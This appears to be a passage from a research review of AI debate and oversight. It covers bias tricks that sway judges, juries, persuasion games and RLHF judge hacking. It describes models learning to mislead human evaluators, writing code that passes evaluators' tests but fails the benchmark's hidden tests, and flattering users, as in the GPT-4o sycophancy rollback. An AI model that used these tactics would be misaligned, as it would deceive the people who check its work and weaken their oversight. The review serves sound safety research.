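Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied style rather than judges' beliefs. For each of four detective stories with known culprits, two AI debaters accused different suspects, one guilty and one innocent. Each debater described the case, made its accusation, and then rebutted the other side. The debaters could interpret the evidence freely but could not invent any. Judges read the debate but not the story.

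In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. The thief wore pointed heels that leave dents in a carpet. The innocent suspect, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with pockets large enough to hide the necklace.

The researchers rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, and left the other side's speeches alone. They used four tricks:

- Anchoring: the debater keeps returning to one fact from the opening and measures everything else against it.
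- Jargon: the debater describes ordinary evidence in legal or forensic terms that add nothing to it.
- Fallacies: the debater relies on a bad inference, such as pretending that only two explanations are possible.
- Verbosity: the debater makes a longer case by adding a further reason and the facts behind it.

Before showing the debates to people, the team tried them on six AI judges. They kept a rewritten debate only if at least one judge moved towards the side with the trick and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. In the debate that worked best, jargon made five of the six switch from the culprit to the innocent suspect. The AI judges thus served as a rough model of people, and the team didn't have to know in advance which wording would work. The study had no unscreened group, so it can't show how much the screening added.

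The finished set had 68 debates, four of them without a trick, and 369 people each judged one debate. They chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the trick was on that side and 49.7% when it was on the other. The average shift towards the manipulated side was 8.6 points, half the gap between those figures (p = 0.002, 95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2 points).

The individual tricks had estimated effects of 11.1 points for verbosity, 9.2 for anchoring, 7.2 for jargon and 7.1 for fallacies. None was statistically significant alone, since only about 75 people saw each, and there was no sign that one worked better than another. The verbosity effect may not be a bias, because the longer speeches contained an extra relevant reason that a judge could reasonably give weight to.

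Among the 72 people who read a debate without any trick, 70.8% chose the first speaker's suspect. Adding a trick to the first speaker's side did not raise that share, so the average effect comes from tricks on the second speaker's side, which reduced the first speaker's lead. This pattern could be noise because the comparison group was so small, or the first speaker may have had little left to gain.

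Judges were right about 51% of the time, with or without a trick. The tricks didn't change average accuracy because the researchers gave them to the honest and dishonest sides equally often, and truth had almost no advantage in these debates anyway. The study therefore shows that style can win votes, but not that it helps liars more than honest debaters. Any of the four tricks can help either side, and so could long arguments in the experiment by Parrish and colleagues. If both debaters learned the tricks equally well, verdicts would depend less on the evidence but wouldn't favor the dishonest side.

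Speaking order might matter more than any of the tricks. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the gap may reflect how hard the stories were, because each story used only one order. The honest side spoke first in the stories about the necklace and a missing quarterback, where judges did well, and second in the two where they did badly. Separating order from difficulty would require running the same debate in both orders. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, where debaters also took turns, the AI judge favoured the second speaker.

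People were bad at noticing the tricks. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% reported some bias in it, as did 49% of those who had read a clean one. Only 30% could name the manipulated side. Those who could were less likely to have voted for it (48%, against 63% of the rest), which may mean that spotting a trick protects a judge. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so people may just have been more willing to find fault with the side they had rejected. Experience of judging debates and familiarity with the trick gave no clear protection.

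Liu and colleagues also asked people to explain their verdicts. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of this gap comes from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 people who relied on physical evidence, such as the marks in the carpet, accused the right person. Only 4 of the other 16 did, and many of those 16 focused on the colonel's pockets. Asking judges what physical evidence supports each side before they vote might help. Even so, people who relied on physical evidence sided with the manipulated side 69% of the time, about as often as those who relied on who had the opportunity.

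No debater in this study adapted to a particular judge. The researchers told the models which tricks to use, and every reader of a given debate saw the same text.

### Whether a jury is harder to fool

One response to judge hacking is to use several judges. If they have different blind spots, an argument that fools one will usually fail to fool a majority. *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) makes the theoretical case for this approach, and Carro and colleagues set out to test it.

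Suppose three judges each get 100 of 10,000 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, we would expect two or more of them to be wrong on only about three questions. A jury like that could make it much easier to meet the error limit in Irving's protocol for a judge who is sometimes wrong. But if all three get the same 100 questions wrong, the jury does no better than one judge. Larger juries have the same weakness, as Voudouris and colleagues point out.

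Jurors also have to be right more often than not. If each one is right with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each juror independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. If each has a 40% chance, the figures are 35% and 29%, so adding jurors makes the verdict less accurate.

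To test this on people, Carro and colleagues grouped judges who had already read the same debate into 72 juries of three, whose members never met. The majority vote was right 43.1% of the time using the judges' answers from before the debate and 62.5% using their answers from after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Weighting lets one confident juror outvote two unsure ones. For example, if two jurors choose the false answer with confidences of 30 and 40, and the third chooses the true one with 90, the true answer wins by 90 to 70.

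Weighted voting had the highest accuracy of any method they tried with people, but it beat simple voting by only two juries, 47 to 45. The reported significance (p = 0.028 for both methods) is for the improvement from before the debate to after it, so it doesn't establish that a jury beats a single judge. Across the three experiments that supplied the jurors, 58.6% of individuals were right after the debate, and the formula predicts 62.8% for independent juries of three at that level. Voting therefore gained roughly four points over individuals, about what we would expect from pooling separate guesses.

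Weighting votes by confidence helps only if confident jurors are more often right. They were in this study, where 74.0% of judgments with a confidence of at least 75 were correct, compared with 61.3% overall. In the detective debates, however, judges who gave the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the trick. Weighting votes by confidence there would have given more influence to the judges who were fooled.

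In half of the juries, most members had also started with the wrong general belief about the topic. Even after a debate and a weighted vote, these juries were right only 44.4% of the time, compared with 86.1% for juries in which most members had started with the right belief.

Discussion didn't reliably improve people's accuracy. In one version, a coordinator brought small groups together in a chat room for three to ten minutes after the debate. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite answers, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

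Panels of AI judges gained little more. The majority-vote accuracy of three copies of Sonnet 4 rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, which isn't a significant gain, and seven copies did no better than three. Requiring the copies to agree lowered accuracy, because judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority view. In panels of three copies where most members had been given the true view, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% during the discussion.

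In panels of three copies of Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their minds more often when they were right (25.8%) than when they were wrong (17.7%). The same was true in panels of seven copies (16.5% against 8.6%). The pattern reversed when panels mixed five models with different personas. In mixed panels of seven, judges in the minority changed their minds 27.8% of the time when they were wrong and 11.1% when they were right. Discussion raised the accuracy of these mixed panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, the study's clearest support for the idea that judges should differ. The panels varied models and personas together, so it isn't clear which helped. The study also didn't test voting without discussion in mixed panels, which would be closer to what the theory recommends.

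These experiments don't test a jury against a debater that is trying to exploit it. The researchers assigned the statements that the debaters argued for, so the debaters couldn't search for claims that most jurors get wrong. Voudouris and colleagues consider this worst case to be the one that matters, and majority voting makes it worse. If a debater finds a false claim that fools 70% of people, a majority of three independent jurors will accept it 78% of the time, and a majority of seven will accept it 87% of the time.

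## Tests of whether persuasive models track what their listener thinks

To choose a false claim that a judge will accept, a debater needs some idea of what the judge is likely to miss. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others know and want "theory of mind", and language models do well on many written tests of it. In a classic one, Sally puts her marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she isn't looking, and the test-taker has to say where she will look for it. A model can pass simply by knowing that people look for things where they last saw them. It also only has to predict what Sally will do, whereas an AI debater has to find out what the judge thinks and then change it.

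### A game of choosing what to reveal

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, built a game called MindGames to test whether persuaders track what their listener thinks. A persuader talks with a target, who must choose one of three proposals, for example about AI policy. Each proposal can raise, lower or leave unchanged three things: safety and control, development speed, and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five at first. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each thing, and prefers the proposal whose known effects suit it best. The persuader can hold facts back but can't state false ones.

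In one sample round, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target initially prefers C. The target likes public trust and dislikes fast development. In the table, a proposal gains a point for each known effect the target welcomes and loses one for each unwelcome effect. The revealed facts come from the paper, and the starting scores are invented to fit the rules of the game.

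| What the persuader has revealed | A | B | C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A slows development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (it keeps its first choice in a tie) |
| Also that C speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Also that B slows development and raises public trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

So the persuader has to praise A, criticise C and keep quiet about B, which is the best proposal for this target. The researchers built every round this way, so a persuader who wins has led the target to a worse choice than it would have made with all the facts. A consultant does something similar when it gets a judge to accept a false answer by quoting selectively.

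A persuader can also win by luck. Of the nine effects, two have to come out, two have to stay hidden, and the other five make no difference. If the persuader reveals n facts at random, with repeats allowed, its chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of never revealing a damaging fact, and the bracket is the chance of then revealing both useful facts. The product peaks at 7.5%, with six facts. Moore and colleagues tested scores against a higher threshold of 10%.

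In some games, the persuader saw a panel listing what the target knew and wanted, while in others it had to ask. The target was a simple program that answered such questions truthfully but gave no information unprompted. Flattery and persistence had no effect on it.

The 124 human persuaders won 29% of games when they had to ask and 22% when they had the panel, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, won 78% of games with the panel. Without the panel, its win rate was 11 percentage points lower than the human persuaders' and did not reliably beat the 10% threshold.

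The models rarely asked the questions they needed to. People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. In its first message, o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people. In one game that it won, o1-preview praised proposal A for speeding up development and said it understood that public trust was important to the target. It didn't ask what the target wanted until its seventh message, and the target replied that it disliked both faster development and public trust.

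Some changes to the instructions raised o1-preview's win rate without the panel from about 20%. It won 60% of games when shown a transcript of a well-played game, and 80% when it had to choose explicitly between asking and revealing on each turn. A hint that it might want to ask about the target's preferences didn't help. Each variant had only 20 games, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that o1-preview could use information about the target well but didn't ask for it, and that a developer could fix that by accident.

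### The same game with real people

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the game with OpenAI's o3 and then replaced the program with people. The study has three experiments:

- The target is the same program as before.
- The target is a person playing a role. The researchers assign this person's likes and dislikes and pay a bonus for choosing the best proposal by those standards.
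- The target is a person acting on their own preferences, which the researchers estimate from a survey.

In each experiment, some persuaders saw a panel describing the target and others had to learn about the target themselves. In the third experiment, the panel showed the target's survey answers, and persuaders were told which proposal to promote but were not given likes and dislikes of their own. The table shows how often the target ended up choosing the persuader's proposal.

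| Target | People, no panel | o3, no panel | People with panel | o3 with panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| Person playing a role | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| Person with own preferences | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Without the panel, o3 did very poorly against the program but persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did. Its leads over them, of 17 and 6 points, were not statistically significant. It still did not ask better questions. In the role-playing experiment, it asked about the target's knowledge or preferences only 0.4 times per game, while revealing 4.4 facts.

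People made this easier for o3 by volunteering information. For example, a target might ask which option was best for the environment, which shows the persuader what they care about. People may also have been happy to go along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good, whereas the program stuck with its first choice.

To separate these effects, the researchers worked out what the program would have chosen after hearing the same facts as each person. In the role-playing experiment without the panel, o3 persuaded 51% of people, but its messages would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. Human persuaders persuaded 34% of people and would also have persuaded the program 2% of the time. So most of the persuasion, by both people and o3, didn't depend on picking the right facts for this target.

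The people who gave in did as well by their assigned preferences as the program would have in 81% of games, and better in the other 19%. Proposal A was sometimes better for them than their initial choice, though B would have been better still. The 51% is therefore less alarming than it looks, because some of the people counted as persuaded had accepted a reasonable compromise.

In the third experiment, o3 may also have changed what people wanted. In one transcript, it argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. That argument would have no effect on a program with fixed preferences.

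The results with real people are much noisier than those with the program. The researchers dropped 182 of 413 role-playing games because the target's first choice didn't match the assigned preferences, and 224 of 422 games in the third experiment for a similar reason. The 94% comes from 18 games. The difference between o3's scores with and without the panel in that experiment is no longer significant under looser rules for dropping games.

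Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 shows no evidence of the human ability to plan around another person's mind, and that it persuades by matching familiar arguments to situations. But they acknowledge that o3 may also have failed against the program because it plans poorly over several steps or because the program was an unnatural conversation partner. For oversight, the cause of the failure matters less than the fact that it didn't carry over to people.

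### Personal details against sheer quantity

A persuader that doesn't know which argument will work can offer many. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compared this approach with tailoring arguments to the listener. They had language models talk to 76,977 adults in the UK about political issues and measured how far people's agreement with a policy moved on a 100-point scale.

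Researchers tailored persuasive conversations in three ways. Some models received the person's starting opinion and reasons for it. Others were trained on conversations labelled with these and nine further details, such as age and party. In a third version, a separate model used the same details to predict which of several possible replies would change the person's mind most. On average, these methods added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, and none ever added more than one point. An instruction to argue with facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a plain instruction to be persuasive. Some techniques from psychology, such as recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction.

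Knowing the listener may still help a model persuade, despite these results. A person's age and party reveal little about which fact that person is missing, whereas the panel in MindGames supplied that information. A model that predicted belief change from the conversation, without personal details, made open models 2.32 points more persuasive. Predicting what persuades people in general, given what this person has said so far, seems to help more than a profile.

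Some evidence on tailoring is positive. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that GPT-4 has beaten human debaters when it had demographic information about the person it was talking to, but also cites other large studies that found little benefit over strong generic prompts. According to *Tailored Truths* (2025), GPT-4's lead over people without such information was not statistically significant.

AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders also seems to come from quantity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about 95 seconds. After some of the debaters had practised against the AI, its lead was still 4.1 points. When the researchers held the AI to roughly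 human length and speed, the lead disappeared.

The limit also cut the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Most human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts, and their conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

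This doesn't quite settle whether tailoring or information persuades more, because the researchers had told the AI to persuade by providing information. An AI told to probe its listener's values might have done better or worse. The researchers also don't know why making more claims is more persuasive. They suggest, among other explanations, that a longer list is more likely to include an argument that a particular person is receptive to. If so, an AI with a poor model of the judge can compensate by making more arguments.

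The claims didn't have to be true to persuade. The total number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims, and how much listeners suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. A persuader that succeeds by making many claims can therefore succeed on either side of a question.

### Predicting how a listener will decide

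A model trained or prompted to tailor its arguments may still be bad at predicting what will persuade people. *Tailored Truths* mentions studies in which the passages that a language model predicted would be persuasive often weren't the ones people found persuasive. Models also tend to overestimate how rational people are.

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, tried to improve models' predictions with equations from psychology and economics. They used trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, dating from 1674 to 1913. A prosecutor reveals evidence in stages, and a language model playing the court decides whether to convict. One of the equations describes how the court's belief changes:

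odds of guilt afterwards = (strength of evidence)^β × (odds of guilt before)^α

The strength of evidence is how many times likelier the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if innocent. If α and β are both 1, the court updates exactly as probability theory requires. Suppose the court starts with a 25% probability of guilt (odds of 1 to 3) and hears evidence that is six times likelier if the defendant is guilty. The ideal court ends at 67%. If α stays at 1, a court with a β of 0.5 underreacts and ends at 45%, and one with a β of 2 overreacts and ends at 92%. A prosecutor who knows β can therefore predict whether this evidence will be enough.

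When prompted with rules for updating on evidence, large models changed their verdicts in roughly the right way, but small ones didn't do so consistently. Even large models deviated from ideal updating when told to follow it, and gave more weight to early evidence. Training small models to match the equations' answers reduced their average error by 26.5% in settings they hadn't seen. A model can therefore learn to imitate an equation, but this helps predict people only if the equation describes them.

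The closest test of that used real verdicts from 56,623 cases. For each court session, the researchers estimated α and β from the verdicts and gave those estimates to a model playing the court. Stronger models matched the real verdicts roughly 4.7% to 9.1% more often this way than when they were asked to adopt a persona. Some advantage is expected because the estimates came from the verdicts of the same sessions. The result still suggests that someone's past decisions are a better basis for a judge model than a description of who they are.

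Cheng and colleagues also trained small models as prosecutors. Those that practised on courts with a mix of biases changed beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those that practised only on ideal reasoners. Their improvements included stressing causes, anticipating objections and using weak evidence more carefully, which would probably help with most listeners. But the courts were language models too, so the gain may not carry over to people.

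### What a low score says about a judge's safety

Developers may want to use a test like MindGames to check whether a model could manipulate its overseers. o3's results are a good reason not to be reassured by a low score, since it scored only 6% against the program but persuaded about half of the people.

A higher score may also add less persuasive power than expected. The panel gave o3 what it could have learned by asking good questions, so the resulting improvement is a rough upper limit on what better questioning could achieve. With role-playing people, the improvement was 15 points, which could be due to chance. It was much larger with people acting on their own preferences, but that result is the least reliable in the study. In the political conversations, personal details played a similar part and added less than a point. We expect tailoring to matter most when the same facts help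 with one listener and hurt with another, as in MindGames.

These tasks resemble consultancy more than debate because nobody argues for the other side. In the sample round, an opponent defending B could reveal the two missing facts and win, so the persuader would gain nothing by staying silent about B. An opponent might also challenge some of the AI's 37 claims, though probably not all in the time available.

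Debates also usually limit how much each side can say, so neither side can win by quantity alone. This removes the advantage that AI had over the elite debaters, but it may make choosing the right fact for a particular judge more important. The political experiments can't show which effect is larger. They also can't show whether arguing for the truth gives a side an advantage, because most of their issues have no correct answer.

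The persuaders in these conversations also met each target only briefly, so they had little chance to learn about that person and mostly had to guess. Carro and colleagues found that debaters who received a description of their judge tended to take that judge's side. An AI trained on a judge's verdicts can learn far more, because it receives thousands of rewards that depend on what that judge accepts. It could become very good at predicting the judge without learning to ask questions, and it might still fail MindGames.

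## Optimising a single model for a judge's approval

Several groups have trained a single model on a judge's approval and checked whether its answers became more accurate or only more convincing.

### How rewards build a judge model

In one common training method, a model writes eight answers to the same question and the judge scores each one. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the judge gives all eight the same score, the model therefore learns nothing from that question.

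A wrong answer that the judge accepts earns the same reward as a right one. On an easy question this does little harm, because most of the eight answers are right and the judge mostly prefers them. On a hard question, all eight may be wrong. Any differences in their scores then reflect only how convincing the judge finds each one, so that is all the model can learn. Training therefore teaches the model more about the judge's errors when the questions are harder for the model.

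Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study this process with an idealised formula for RLHF:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × e^(β × score)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores.

The question about why the pilot dumped her cargo can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Before training, the model gives the true answer (the crates) 60% of the time, defends the fuel answer clumsily 30% of the time, and defends it with the atmospheric quotation about a long journey home 10% of the time. The judge accepts the true answer 80% of the time, the clumsy defence 10% of the time, and the defence with the quotation 90% of the time. We use these acceptance rates as the scores.

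| β | True answer | Clumsy false answer | False answer with quotation | Judge's approval of all answers | Judge's approval of false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| 5 | 78% | 1% | 21% | 81% | 86% |
| 20 | 45% | 0% | 55% | 86% | 90% |

Moderate training makes the model more accurate, because the clumsy false answers disappear. Further training makes it less accurate than it was at the start, while approval keeps rising, as the model in effect learns that the quotation persuades this judge. A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell when accuracy began to fall.

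Training a model for a judge's approval strengthens what the model already does. Shapira and colleagues prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is associated with higher scores among the answers the model would already give, with extra weight on the highest scores. If the model had never written the quotation, no reward could have reinforced it. This result holds only approximately in real training, but a model pushed far enough toward the judge's approval becomes a human simulator.

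### Training that misled human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem from a standard benchmark.

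The team used substitutes for human verdicts as the reward. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on arguments about stories and the other on people's preferences on Chatbot Arena. For the programming tasks, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest of the benchmark's tests. The team chose this rule because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

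They then hired people to judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which was which. Thirty-five people judged the story answers, with the story in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers people accepted | People's overall error rate |
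|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built from verdicts on story arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, reward model built from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Wen and colleagues don't report how often people approved right answers. But approval rose less for all answers together than for wrong ones, so it must have risen even less for right answers, or fallen. The truth advantage therefore shrank in every setting, provided that the wrong answers in the third column are typical. Those answers come from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

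Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model's work. When checking programs, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it.

Wen and colleagues read the transcripts and found that, before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. When it argued that free access to journals would increase publishers' funds, for example, it supplied passages full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

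The trained model wrote longer, more tangled loops and conditions and fewer separate functions, so evaluators found its code harder to follow and relied on tests. It also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

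Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. But it may have learned only to write programs that handle small, ordinary inputs correctly, which would be enough to pass almost any simple test.

This may also explain why a known method of detecting deception failed. An earlier model had been built to deliberately write flawed programs whenever it saw a trigger, and a probe, which reads a model's internal activity, detected those programs almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on the model they had trained to write programs, and it did little better than guessing. A model with a habit of writing code that passes simple tests may have no internal sign of deception for a probe to detect.

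As a control, they also trained models with a reward for being correct. Correctness rose, and people accepted wrong answers far less often than after training with the substitute rewards. So the misleading behaviour came from the substitute rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself. On the story questions, however, people were often unsure about these models' answers, because the training had not rewarded good explanations.

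### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the story experiments had a serious flaw. They inspected the code and found that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The model in training received only a fragment of about 480 tokens (words or parts of words) from stories that average about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the fragments didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

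The model therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it. In a rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time. Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of judge hacking. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

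The critics reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. The programming task had a milder version of the problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long to fit, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But the critics write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on the programming task.

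Wen's team replies in the same post that many developers cut off long inputs, and that the team deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

That reply has some force, because overseers will often lack the information they need. But in the cases that worry people most, the AI knows more than its judge and could tell the truth. The model in the story experiments mostly didn't know the answer and could only try to be persuasive, so its results probably exaggerate what would happen with a model that did know. The programming result is better evidence, although its judges were ten students and its model was small by current standards.

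Later work has found the same pattern with AI judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), models of up to 14 billion parameters answered school maths problems and judged their own answers without seeing the solutions. Over five rounds of training, the share of answers they approved rose to about 90% while accuracy stayed flat. The experimenters had kept the models from reasoning at length, which lowered their accuracy and left more wrong answers that training could make more convincing.

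### The judge's ability or the gap

A model may hack its judge because it is more capable than the judge. Engels and colleagues' ratings imply that oversight gets harder as the overseer falls further behind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report that a single model quickly learned to exploit a weaker judge, and they write that the problem worsens when the judge is weaker than the model. Judge hacking may instead depend on the judge's own ability, regardless of the gap. Most experiments can't separate these two explanations, because using a better judge also changes the gap.

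Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them by pairing two models with several AI judges. The models had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and solved school maths problems. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and came from several developers. They saw the problem and the solution but were not given the correct answer. The study covers 12 pairings in which the judge stayed fixed throughout training.

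Wang measured how far each judge deteriorated using the fooled fraction:

fooled fraction = (share of wrong answers accepted now − share accepted at the start) / (1 − share accepted at the start)

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at the start and 60% later, the fooled fraction is 0.4/0.8, or 50%. Wang chose two comparisons in advance. In each, the first pairing has the larger gap in the judge's favour, so its judge should take longer to fool if the gap is what matters.

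| Model and judge (billions of parameters) | Judge's lead over the model | Training steps until half fooled | Fooled fraction late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 3 | 2.40 | 26 | 82% |
| 1.5 and 7 | 1.49 | 90 | 41% |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 1.76 | 19 | 98% |
| 1.5 and 3 | 0.99 | 37 | 65% |

A judge's lead compares, on a log-odds scale, how well it tells right solutions from wrong ones with how well the model solves problems. In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead broke down sooner and more severely. The judge that lasted longer was better in absolute terms at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

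Across all 12 pairings, the judge's initial skill at telling right from wrong solutions had a correlation of −0.69 with the fooled fraction late in training. The correlation for the judge's lead over the model was −0.30, which could be due to chance. So the judge's own ability seems to be the better predictor, at least of how extensive the hacking becomes. But Wang couldn't formally rule out an effect of the lead, because with only two models, the lead is the judge's skill minus one of two constants, and the two measures are correlated. Only one judge was smaller than its model, and it solved the problems about as well, so the study provides little evidence about models far ahead of their judges.

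A judge's size didn't determine how good it was, either. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each from a different developer, ended with fooled fractions of 37%, 67% and 85% against the smaller model.

Judges approved more answers as training went on, but the models didn't get better at maths. In the worst pairing, the judge's approval rate on new problems rose from 62% to 100%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points. The smaller model made no detectable gain even with that reward, so its judges don't explain its failure to improve.

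The wrong answers that passed mostly came from ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions, so whatever these small models had learned about their judges, it wasn't an elaborate trick. One solution correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge, the best in the study, accepted it.

### Flattery in a deployed system

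Judge hacking has also occurred in a publicly released model. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it four days later. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked useful alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company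 had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same kind of approval, including thumbs-up ratings, that had helped cause the problem.

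This is one company's account of its own mistake, and the company published no data and didn't say how much each signal contributed. Still, the account describes ordinary training for a real product. Chandna and colleagues doubt the size of Wen's effect but accept that optimising for users' approval has misled people in practice. They distinguish this from the more usual kind of RLHF, in which paid raters provide the feedback.

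Shapira and colleagues looked for a similar bias in publicly available reward models. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On about 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The team then had a language model write many answers and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers produced more flattery on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and more corrections on the rest.

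### Better judges and fresh feedback

Better judges slowed the hacking and made it less severe, but did not stop it. In the story task, accuracy rose once the reward model and the language model could both read the story. In Wang's study, the larger judge from each developer was harder to fool than the smaller one. But even the best judge in that study went from accepting 16% of the smaller model's wrong answers to accepting 47%, and from 22% to 54% for the larger model, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

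A judge as capable as the model isn't enough either. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the same system served as both judge and model. A model that judges its own work may miss its own mistakes.

The room for hacking also depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model gets 21% of questions right, the judge's pass rate can exceed the model's accuracy by at most 79 points. In one of the self-judging experiments with that accuracy, the gap reached 73.5 points. If the model gets 95% right, the gap can be at most 5 points. Better judges may therefore seem to work on tasks the model has nearly mastered, but this may tell us little about the tasks on which people most need help.

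Developers could also keep asking people to rate the model's latest outputs, and use the ratings to update the reward model. This should fix errors that only the reward model makes. For instance, if a model answers "A" to every question, people will notice and mark it down. Some tricks also work only on a particular judge. When Wang took the wrong answers that had fooled the weakest of the main judges and showed them to a judge from a second developer, few fooled it. Those that had fooled stronger judges worked more often.

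Fresh feedback won't fix people's own errors. In Wen's first story setting, people approved about 41% of wrong answers before the model was trained and 65% after. A reward model trained on the later verdicts would learn to reward the tactics that had fooled them. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings were also fresh feedback, and they seem to have made things worse.

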